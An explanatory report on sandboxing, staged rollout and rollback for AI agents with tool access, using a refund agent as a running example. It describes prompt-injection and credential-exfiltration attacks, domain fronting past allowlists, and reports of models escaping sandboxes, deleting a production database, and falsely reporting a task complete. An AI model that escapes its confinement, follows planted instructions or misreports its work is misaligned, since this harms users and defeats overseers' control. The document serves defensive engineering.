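# Sandboxing, staged rollout and rollback: limiting the damage when an AI system with tool access fails

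## How an AI system with tools causes damage, and what can limit it

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, that runs in a loop with access to tools. The tools let it run commands on a computer, change records in a database, move money or send messages. Engineers use the term "side effect" for a change that a tool makes outside the model's conversation. A reader can ignore a mistake in a chatbot's answer, but an agent may already have sent money to the wrong customer by the time anyone notices.

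Organisations that adopt agents can limit the damage from bad side effects with three practices from ordinary software engineering. A sandbox restricts the files, processes and network addresses that a program can reach, and the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) enforces the restriction. A staged rollout starts a new system with a small share of the work, users or permissions, and expands that share only after checks. Rollback returns software or data to an earlier state. Researchers have since also proposed holding back an agent's effects until a person or a program has checked the whole task. Sandboxing, staged rollout and rollback are designed on the assumption that the agent will fail at some point. They are meant to reduce the damage from that failure, not to make the model more accurate.

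### How an error becomes a side effect

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has one tool that reads orders, one that issues refunds through a payment service, and one that emails customers. A customer writes that a $400 coffee machine leaks and asks for the money back.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Applied to the refund agent, it runs like this:

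1. The software around the model, known as the harness, assembles a prompt from the retailer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the customer's order.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and requests a refund of $400. The harness passes the request to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation.
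5. The model requests an email to the customer. Once its output contains no further tool call, the loop ends with a closing message, such as a note that the refund is complete.

The money moves in step 4, before the agent writes its closing message, which is the part a supervisor would most naturally read. The gap is wider in a longer job, since an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before that message, as Bolin notes.

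In computer science, an effect "commits" when it becomes permanent or visible to others. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cordon* that current agent software typically checks or approves each tool call separately, then executes it directly on the underlying system. An effect therefore commits as soon as the harness runs the call, before anyone has seen what the task as a whole will do.

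The loop also feeds each result into the next decision, so one misread result can make every later step wrong. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells a case from a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, who asked it to move some files into a new sub-directory. The command to create the sub-directory failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and tried to move the files there, which destroyed them one by one. It then listed the old directory, took its emptiness as confirmation that the files had moved, and reported that this stage of the work was complete. The account rests on one user's post, since deleted, but this kind of failure doesn't require unusual conditions.

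Some products require a person to approve every tool call by default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that users sometimes stop paying attention to the approval prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic reads this as a move from approving actions to watching them.

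That reading is plausible, and watching the system may well be enough when it writes code on a programmer's own machine. But an interruption only stops the next call and doesn't reverse a refund that went out a minute ago. Supervision is also less common on harder work. Among tool calls from Anthropic's business customers, 87% of those in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex.

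### Mistakes, planted instructions and software faults

Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days and the coffee machine is 45 days old. The retailer can lose its $400 in three different ways.

The model may misread a date, or treat a sympathetic complaint as grounds for an exception, and request a refund that the policy forbids. Digital Today relays a similar account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. The same article describes a beverage maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Errors like these tend to be hard to notice because each improper refund, for example, looks like a normal one.

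Somebody may also have planted an instruction in the material that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The customer's message and the retailer's instructions reach the model as text in the same prompt, so a line in the customer's email telling the agent to waive the return period may work as though the retailer had written it. The customer, who cannot issue refunds, would then be using the agent's power to do so. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outside testers to attempt them, but states that even together these defences are no guarantee. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, warns that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a route for intruders.

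The remaining possibility is a fault in the surrounding software. Suppose the refund was legitimate. The payment service carries it out, but the confirmation arrives too late and the harness records a failure. The model receives an error message and reasonably requests the refund again. The customer now has $800 from two refunds, even though the model made no error and no attacker was involved.

Faults of this last kind get less attention than the other two and probably deserve more. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) examined about 57,780 development records (bug reports, code changes and release notes) from 30 open-source agents and classed 45.3% of them as concerning the harness, with some in every project. This percentage reflects where developers spend their effort, and a good part of that must be routine upkeep, so it does not mean that the harness causes 45% of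 failures in use. It does show that a buyer (the organisation that adopts an agent and sets its permissions) cannot judge an agent by its model alone.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response and the harness code handles it badly. Many raise no error message. They are also hard to reproduce, because the model may word its response differently next time.

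*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a failure from the Mandiant report that involved no attacker, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid requests to other services in under an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

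How to prevent a failure depends on its cause. A better model may misread fewer dates, but it will not fix a payment service that responds late. Limits on the effects apply more broadly. For example, a cap on refunds holds whether the bad request came from a misreading, an attacker or a timeout.

### Blast radius

Engineers use "blast radius" to mean everything that one failure could change. It depends on the agent's reach and its credentials (the keys and tokens that identify it to other services), not on the job the buyer intended it to do. If the refund agent's payment key also permits transfers to any bank account, those transfers are inside the blast radius, even if no instruction mentions them. A key's credential scope is the set of operations it permits, regardless of where someone uses it.

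Buyers often set this scope too wide. The accounting agent could read and write the company's billing databases directly. Churchill argues that it needed only to read the ledger and, at most, propose corrections for someone else to apply. ITPro reports that a coding agent at PocketOS, a car-rental software firm, deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in a single request.

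Damage can spread further through neighbouring systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical case similar to the retailer's. An organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, uses permission decisions that the agent stored earlier, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

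Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads system logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each call is routine, but together they may publish the key. The refund agent has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it could use its tools for reading orders and sending emails to send one customer's address to another.

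### A rough formula for the damage

Let *n* be the number of tasks that the agent completes before someone stops the fault, *p* the chance that a task includes a harmful act, *c* the cost of such an act, and *r* the share of that cost that the buyer later recovers. The expected damage is then

D = n × p × c × (1 − r)

Sandboxes and narrow credentials lower *c* by limiting what each failure can reach. Staged rollout lowers *n*. Rollback and compensation both raise *r*. Compensation is a new action that offsets the old one without erasing it, such as charging the customer again.

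Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 tasks a day and a fault runs for three days. If one task in 500 ends in a wrong refund, the agent issues about 12 wrong refunds, each costing $400. The table adds one limit at a time.

| Limits in force | n | p | c | r | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 0.002 | $400 | 0 | $4,800 |
| $100 cap on refunds | 6,000 | 0.002 | $100 | 0 | $1,200 |
| Cap, and only 5% of traffic | 300 | 0.002 | $100 | 0 | $60 |
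| Cap, 5% of traffic, and half the money recovered | 300 | 0.002 | $100 | 0.5 | $30 |

The cap has to apply to the total refunded on an order, or four refunds of $100 could exceed it. Because the factors multiply, the sequence of the steps doesn't change the final figure, but it greatly changes how useful each step looks. Recovering half the money saves $2,400 if it is the only limit in force and $30 if it comes last. Some of the disagreement over which limit deserves the most investment comes from different assumptions about which limits are already in place.

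D is an average, and it is a fair guide to any one episode only if failures are independent. If they are, the retailer will see more than 20 wrong refunds in only about one such episode in a hundred. But real failures often share a cause. A bug affects every task that touches it, and an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-500 chance that a software update breaks the date check and every task ends in a wrong refund. The average loss is still $4,800, but now 499 episodes cost nothing and one costs $2.4 million. With the cap and the 5% share in place, that one episode costs $30,000.

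The formula uses a fixed detection time of three days, whatever the volume of work. At 5% of traffic, it gives an expected 0.6 wrong refunds in those three days, so most likely there are none to notice. The fault may then run longer than it would at full volume, which makes the $60 estimate optimistic.

A single figure for *c* also hides how a loss can grow within one task. The accounting agent's loss came from one task, so *n* was 1, and a staged rollout would only have changed the odds that this agent encountered the bad record. Its requests cost a little over $3 each. Churchill recommends a ceiling that the software checks before every paid request. A ceiling that stopped the agent at the 200th request would have kept the bill under $700. Some harm is not financial and cannot be recovered with a refund. Vanlightly points out, for example, that an email cannot be unread.

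### Four positions

Organisations can combine limits. The conclusion of the six agencies' guidance, quoted by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, asks organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. But each limit costs money, delays work or makes an agent less useful, and people disagree about which limits should take priority.

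- Confine the agent first, so that whatever goes wrong, and for whatever reason, it can reach little of value.
- Widen its access by stages, because only real work will show how the agent behaves, and a small share of that work exposes the buyer to a small share of the loss.
- Let it act and undo its mistakes, because mistakes will get past every precaution and an agent that must keep stopping for permission saves nobody much time.
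- Hold its effects back until the whole task has passed a check, because some harm shows only when the steps appear together, and some effects are beyond recall once they commit.

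## The case for confining the agent first: sandboxing

Anthropic and OpenAI justify the sandboxes in their coding agents on the grounds that people who must approve every command tend to stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. Both companies argue that the developer should instead set limits on files and network addresses in advance and let the agent work freely within them. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex then asks for approval only when a task needs something beyond those limits.

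In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen writes that without a sandbox, developers using Codex on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let the agent run everything unchecked.

### Approval fatigue

Most of the evidence that people stop reading permission prompts comes from Anthropic. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Neither figure is strong evidence that users stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

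The second of these posts also describes an experiment, which is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

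The decline fits the fatigue argument, but the starting rate is more worrying, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers may well do better on their own machines. Anthropic also published the study in support of a product change. Even so, developers would have to do several times better before approving commands one by one became a reliable safeguard.

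Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't say how many users or sessions this covers, over what period, or how it made the comparison. The figure measures interruptions, not harm. An 84% cut would turn 50 prompts into 8, and a developer might read those 8 more carefully, but the experiment suggests that even a fresh reader misses most of what matters. If the sandbox makes the work safer, it probably does so mainly by limiting what the agent can do, and only slightly by making developers more attentive to the remaining prompts.

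Anthropic also addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the same experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026.

The case for a sandbox rests on the other 11%. A classifier judges a command before it runs and can be wrong, whereas a sandbox uses the operating system to restrict the running program, whatever the model intended. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because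 the instruction came from the employee, a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

### One command inside the sandbox

Suppose a developer at the retailer runs Claude Code on a Linux machine with the sandbox on and asks it to fix the date check in the refund software. The agent runs `npm install` to download the project's code libraries, and one of them comes with a malicious installation script. Anthropic's documentation explains what the script can and cannot do.

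Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap, a Linux tool that gives a program a restricted view of the machine. The command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folder the developer has added. By default it can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, though the developer can block access to them. So the script can read the developer's SSH key, a file used to log in to other machines, but it cannot change the startup file in the developer's home directory.

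The sandbox also protects some files inside the project folder. The command cannot change the settings from which Claude Code loads its permissions, or the hooks that Git runs automatically when a developer saves or merges code. Otherwise, the command could grant itself new permissions or leave behind code that runs later outside the sandbox.

The script makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, when it opens a file or starts another program. The Linux feature seccomp lets the kernel block some kinds of system call. Codex uses it by default on Linux. In Claude Code it is optional and blocks Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine exchange data. A program that can reach the socket of Docker, a common tool for running containers, can effectively control the whole machine. Claude Code's filter doesn't block other system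 calls, which go to the same kernel that the developer's other programs use.

The command can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. When `npm` requests a library, the proxy checks the host name against the network allowlist, which lists the outside addresses the sandboxed program may contact. The list starts empty, so someone has to approve npm's server the first time. If the script then tries to send the SSH key to an attacker's server, the proxy holds the connection because that server isn't on the list. In manual mode, Claude Code then prompts the developer, who may approve the connection out of habit. A stricter setting makes the proxy block the connection without prompting.

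The operating system has to enforce this route, as OpenAI found when it built its Windows sandbox. Its first prototype set environment variables that directed programs' traffic to a dead address. Many programs followed these settings, but any program could ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". OpenAI replaced it with a firewall rule that blocks all outbound traffic from a dedicated Windows user account, which Codex uses to run offline commands.

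The installation script is a separate program that `npm` starts, and it may start others. The operating system passes the restrictions on to all of these programs, so a developer can allow `npm install` without knowing what each library will run.

If the sandbox blocks something, Claude Code reports the failure to the model, which may request to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The developer decides whether to allow this in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without approval. An organisation can turn off these retries, and one that relies on the sandbox for security probably should.

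### Why file limits and network limits need each other

With file limits alone, the script could read the SSH key and send it anywhere. Blocking access to known key files would help, but a developer would have to list every sensitive file on the machine, and the project's own source code would still be exposed.

Network limits alone fail less directly. A script that can write anywhere can add a line to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next time the developer opens one, that line runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full network access. Anthropic warns that if a user turns file isolation off, a sandboxed command can use startup files, installed programs or Claude Code's own settings in this way.

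The combination still leaves a gap, because the agent must be able to write to the project to be useful. Developers later run the project's tests and build scripts, which the agent may have changed, often without a sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* therefore advises treating changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive. Likewise, if the retailer's agent breaks the date check inside its sandbox and the company then installs the new version, the real server will issue wrong refunds.

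### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

Bubblewrap and its macOS counterpart, Seatbelt, restrict ordinary processes on the developer's machine (the host). Other kinds of isolation separate the agent further.

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of running processes, but it shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and intercepts and handles the container's system calls, so the container has far less direct contact with the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel and relies on the hypervisor to isolate it. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are small virtual machines with most of the usual simulated hardware removed so that they start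 quickly.

| Isolation | Still shared with the host | Main cost | Threat it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits (bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | The kernel and, by default, most readable files | Little setup, though some tools fail | Mistakes and planted instructions on a developer's own machine |
| Container (Docker, Podman) | The kernel and any folders the user connects | An image to build and maintain | The same threats in unattended work, with fewer personal files in reach |
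| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The host's kernel, for a much smaller set of requests | Linux only, manual setup and slower system calls | Untrusted code from many customers on shared servers |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware, the hypervisor and any connected folders | A second operating system to start, supply with files and maintain | Code that may attack the kernel |

VirtusLab, a software company that compared 19 tools for confining coding agents, estimates that virtual machines add "an order of magnitude" more operational and conceptual overhead. Anthropic encountered some of this overhead with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained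 that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

Anthropic chose this heavier design for Cowork partly because of its users. Programmers can often judge whether a command looks dangerous, but office workers usually can't, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on the user's approval. The claude.ai chatbot runs code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers, where the company also has to protect customers from one another.

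The stronger kinds of sandbox increasingly seem necessary even without a deliberate attacker. It was reasonable to think otherwise when agents mainly made clumsy mistakes. But Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that more capable models are better at finding routes around a restriction. An agent that runs unattended for hours has many chances to find such a route.

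Stronger isolation protects the host but does little for anything the user connects to the sandbox. Docker advertises its microVM product as safe for agents that run without permission prompts, which is plausible for the developer's computer. But Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that, in any sandbox, an agent with network access can leak what it can read, and an agent with a writable project folder can change the project. Anthropic's experience also suggests that established components are rarely the weak point. gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up in its products, while a proxy the company wrote itself failed. Buyers often can't examine such custom parts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxing products seldom document them well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them.

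### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs a password or key to do its job. Putting the key in a file or an environment variable inside the sandbox exposes it to theft. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by the agent can access any credentials in its environment. A malicious library running there could do the same. Once someone has copied the key, they can use it from another machine, where the sandbox has no effect.

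A proxy can prevent this by holding the key itself. Anthropic describes how the web version of Claude Code does this for GitHub, the service where many companies store their code:

1. The Git program inside the sandbox connects to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request. For example, it checks that the agent is sending code only to the branch (the separate line of work) chosen for the session.
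3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards it.

The real token never enters the sandbox, so no program inside can read or copy it.

The local version of Claude Code offers a similar method, called masking. A sandboxed command gets a meaningless placeholder instead of the key, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to a permitted host. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the replacement, then encrypt it again. Some services require an extra step. Requests to Amazon's cloud, for example, carry a signature calculated from their contents, so the proxy has to sign them again with the real key.

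Masking is easy to misconfigure. If the developer doesn't specify which hosts may receive a key, the proxy supplies it to every host on the allowlist. If the developer masks only part of a file and the search pattern fails to match, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable on Linux. Anthropic recommends blocking the file completely where a pattern might miss the secret.

Codex's cloud service takes a simpler approach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the service provides secrets while it installs the project's software and removes them before the agent starts work. No key remains for the agent to use, even indirectly, which makes this safer than masking but unsuitable for an agent that has to log in to something during the task.

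The retailer's refund agent would need a proxy or some other service to hold its payment key. The agent could then request refunds without possessing the key. It could still request the wrong refunds, because hiding the key does not limit the transactions it permits.

### Default settings in three coding agents

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all offer sandboxes, but their defaults differ considerably. The table is based on their documentation as it stood between June and October 2026. For Gemini CLI, the file and network rows describe the default macOS profile in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

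| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox when first installed | Off | On, in the default permissions mode | User turns on the whole-program sandbox |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, with some protected paths | Project folder |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer | Most files |
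| Network access | Only approved hosts | Off | Open |
| What runs outside | Built-in file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and computer control | Interface and configuration loading, if the user sandboxes only the tools |

Codex has the strictest default of the three. It is close to the setup that Anthropic recommends, which Claude Code users have to turn on themselves. Anthropic's default protection in most plans is now the classifier. A Gemini CLI user who turns on the macOS sandbox without changing other settings gets file limits but no network limits, so a planted instruction could still make the agent send private files to an outside server. Google provides stricter profiles, including some that route traffic through a proxy. It also offers a separate sandbox for individual tools, but buyers should check whether it is active in the installed version.

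The products also behave differently when the sandbox cannot start. By default, Claude Code runs the command anyway, including on native Windows, which its sandbox does not support. OpenAI states that Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen limits. Administrators can set Claude Code to refuse to start when its sandbox is unavailable, and any organisation that relies on the sandbox should use that setting.

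The last row of the table probably matters most to a buyer outside software development. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools, such as access to a customer database, a mailbox or a payment service, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. In Claude Code and Codex, these servers run outside the command sandbox and have separate controls. If the retailer connected its refund tool to either product through an MCP server, the sandbox could work perfectly and still have no effect on refunds. Claude Code users can put local servers inside the boundary by running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, but a payment service on another company's computers would remain outside.

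Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, the project's settings file included a hook, a command that users can configure Claude Code to run automatically, and Claude Code ran it at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading such settings. A sandbox around the agent's commands would not have helped, because the agent had not yet run any.

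### An allowed address can still receive stolen data

Critics of network allowlists object that an address can be both necessary and dangerous. Anthropic learned this from a flaw that an outsider reported in Claude Cowork. The product has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the allowlist. An attacker could place a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

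Many common addresses have the same weakness. For example, anyone can open a GitHub account and receive uploads there. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" setting that blocks unknown addresses but allows AI providers, code hosts, package managers and common cloud services. This is convenient for developers, but it leaves an attacker several places to collect stolen data. The strictest setting blocks even the AI model's provider until the user permits it.

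A program may also disguise its destination. The proxy in Claude Code normally sees the host name a program supplies but cannot read the encrypted traffic that follows. In domain fronting, the program gives the proxy an allowed name and puts a different one inside the encrypted request. If both sites use the same hosting network, that network may deliver the request to the hidden site. Anthropic acknowledges that this could let a program bypass its allowlist.

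The objection is correct, and an allowlist alone shouldn't reassure anyone whose agent can read valuable data. Network limits are still useful, because an allowlist reduces the agent's possible destinations from the whole internet to a few services, and a buyer can then restrict what the agent does with each. After the Cowork flaw, Anthropic added a proxy that inspects requests to its servers and accepts only those that carry the session's own token. An upload to the same address with the attacker's key now fails. Anthropic recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

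Such inspection takes work, and somebody has to write a rule for each service. Limiting what the agent can read is easier, and it cannot leak a file it has not read. All three products do not restrict reading by default.

### Tight limits break ordinary work

The other common objection is that developers will not tolerate a strict sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Wiesen observes that overly tight file limits lead to constant approval requests, which is the problem the sandbox was meant to solve.

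According to Anthropic's list of known problems, Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs cannot connect through the proxy, even to an allowed host. On macOS, the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may reject valid security certificates. For several of these problems, Anthropic suggests excluding the command from the sandbox, which gives the command the developer's full access. Excluding Docker is especially risky because the agent can write a configuration file in the project and then have Docker act on it outside the sandbox.

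There is no published figure for how many people switch a sandbox off, but there is good evidence that they remove other obstacles. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 43% of active command-line users have also created standing permissions for programs such as Python. Because these programs can run almost any code, permitting them amounts to permitting everything. These users would probably turn off a sandbox that kept blocking their tests rather than repair it.

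Better exceptions help developers keep the sandbox on. If a build tool fails because it needs one more folder, the developer can permit that folder and keep the tool inside the sandbox. Gemini CLI can request extra access for a single run of a command, and Claude Code in auto mode can do the same for network addresses. To know what to permit, developers need a log that shows which file or address the sandbox refused. VirtusLab found that few tools provide a good one, and noted that without it developers either guess or disable the isolation.

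An organisation can also take the decision away from individual developers, as OpenAI (2026) describes doing internally. Administrators prohibit the mode that removes Codex's sandbox, block one text-sharing site and allow a short list of known addresses. They also let some routine commands, such as viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI then uses its logs to see how often the network limits block or interrupt people, and adjusts the limits.

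Central control also has gaps. A company can require Claude Code's sandbox and disable the unsandboxed retry, but its developers can still exclude commands through their own settings, because Anthropic provides no lock for that option. Exceptions granted during a task also depend on a person reading the prompt, and the experiment with paid testers gives little reason to trust that this will happen. It is therefore better for a company to use a trial period to find the exceptions its developers need and approve them once, before the agent works unattended.

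## The case for widening access by stages: staged rollout

A sandbox won't stop the agent from issuing a refund that it has permission to make but shouldn't. The retailer can test for such mistakes before launch, but its tests will cover only the problems that somebody thought of. Supporters of staged rollout argue that a buyer learns how an agent behaves mainly by giving it real work, and should therefore give it only a little work at first.

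The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, and extend an agent's access and autonomy only while continuing to assess it.

### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies have little confidence in pre-launch tests. They warn that current evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that an agent may behave differently during evaluation. If they are right, a good test score is weak grounds for granting broad access. A record of real work is better evidence, provided the work could do little harm.

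They recommend starting an agent with a restricted set of actions, increasing its access and independence in phases, continuing to evaluate it, and taking autonomy back after failures. In their example of the alternative, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad permissions and reviews them only once, at launch. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can approve payments while the logs still look legitimate.

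The agencies also recommend isolating high-risk agents from one another and denying them write access to logs. Protecting the logs matters for staged rollout because they are the evidence for giving an agent more access, and an agent with write access could alter that evidence.

They insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval. They would require approval wherever a mistake would be serious, as with system resets or the deletion of critical records, and they ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

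Their advice on reversibility is less detailed. They recommend keeping earlier versions so that an operator can return the agent to known-good behaviour, which repairs the agent but doesn't recover any money. They also ask developers to make completed tasks reversible, without explaining how.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for that test, so the incident is poor evidence about ordinary business agents, but it supports the agencies' assumption that an agent may do something its operators did not expect.

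### Four things a buyer can widen

"Access" covers several settings, and a buyer can widen each of them separately.

| Setting | A cautious start for the refund agent | What this limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 5% of requests, chosen at random | The number of wrong refunds | The size of each one |
| Set of users | Employees' own orders | Who suffers from a fault | Faults that only other customers would trigger |
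| Permissions | Reading orders | What one failure can change | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Freedom to act | An employee approves each refund | Refunds that nobody has seen | Errors that the employee overlooks |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, criticises a framework that measures permissions and autonomy on a single scale, because an agent that reads data continuously without supervision poses different risks from one that can write data but needs approval for every change.

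*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a design that combines the two settings. Every new agent starts in a tier where it can only read and list data. In the second tier it can write, with human approval for high-risk actions. In the third it can modify data while the system flags anomalies for review, and in the top tier it has full access and people audit its work only afterwards.

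A single ladder is easy to run, but it reduces supervision as it adds power. The retailer may want to add supervision instead. If it lets the agent handle $400 refunds, it should probably bring back approval for them, even if the agent has been issuing $40 refunds by itself for months. Widening one setting at a time also helps. If the retailer raises the refund cap and the share of traffic in the same week and wrong refunds increase, it won't know which change to reverse.

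### The refund agent in four stages

The agencies prescribe no thresholds, so the figures in this table are only an illustration of what the retailer might choose.

| Stage | Entry condition | Measures watched | Stop condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent passes its tests, including tests with planted instructions, and its key only permits reading orders | Agreement with staff on each refund and amount | It proposes to send one customer's data to another | Head of customer service |
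| Drafts for approval | Two weeks in shadow mode, with every disagreement explained | Drafts that staff reject, and deliberate errors that they catch | Staff miss more than one deliberate error in ten | Head of customer service |
| Canary: 5% of requests, with a $100 cap per order | A month of drafts, a cap outside the model's control and a rehearsed shutdown | Refund rate compared with staff, repeat refunds, and a random sample checked against policy | A duplicate refund, a refund above the cap, or a daily total above $3,000 | Finance manager to start, anyone on duty to stop |
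| Wider use | The canary has run through a full monthly reconciliation of accounts | The same measures, by refund size and customer group | The same conditions, with a higher daily total, or an unexplained change in behaviour | Finance manager for each increase, anyone on duty to stop |

In shadow mode, staff handle every request as before while the agent works on a copy. The harness records the refunds and emails the agent proposes but carries out none of them. This prevents mistaken refunds, but it also hides some faults. For example, the harness has to simulate the payment service's reply, so the late confirmation that leads to a double refund will never occur. Staff also make mistakes and occasional exceptions, so a difference between their decision and the agent's doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. Because the agent reads real customer records, the retailer needs the network limits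 of a sandbox even in shadow mode.

When the agent starts drafting refunds for approval, approval fatigue becomes the main risk. AWS adds that reviewers need to see the agent's reasoning, its data and the possible consequences along with the proposed action. A low rejection rate could mean the agent is good or the reviewers have stopped paying attention. The retailer can find out which by adding a few drafts with deliberate errors, such as a refund on day 45, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

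AWS's trust score is vulnerable to the same confusion. The score runs from 0 to 100, and its safety component is capped according to how often people reject the agent's proposals. A 30% rejection rate caps safety at 70. A reviewer who approves everything removes that cap and helps the agent earn promotion.

The canary is the first stage in which the agent moves money by itself. It receives about 100 of the retailer's 2,000 daily requests and can refund up to $100 per order, while larger refunds still go to staff. The payment service, or a proxy in front of it, has to enforce the cap, because the model may not follow a limit that is only written in the prompt. Wrong refunds on every request would total at most $10,000 a day, and the $3,000 daily ceiling would stop the agent well before that.

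A clean month in the canary is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle the $400 coffee machine, since it never handled a refund of that size. A hundred requests a day may also be too few to reveal a rare fault. Customers complain when the retailer refuses a refund but seldom when they receive one they weren't due, so somebody has to check a random sample of completed refunds against the policy.

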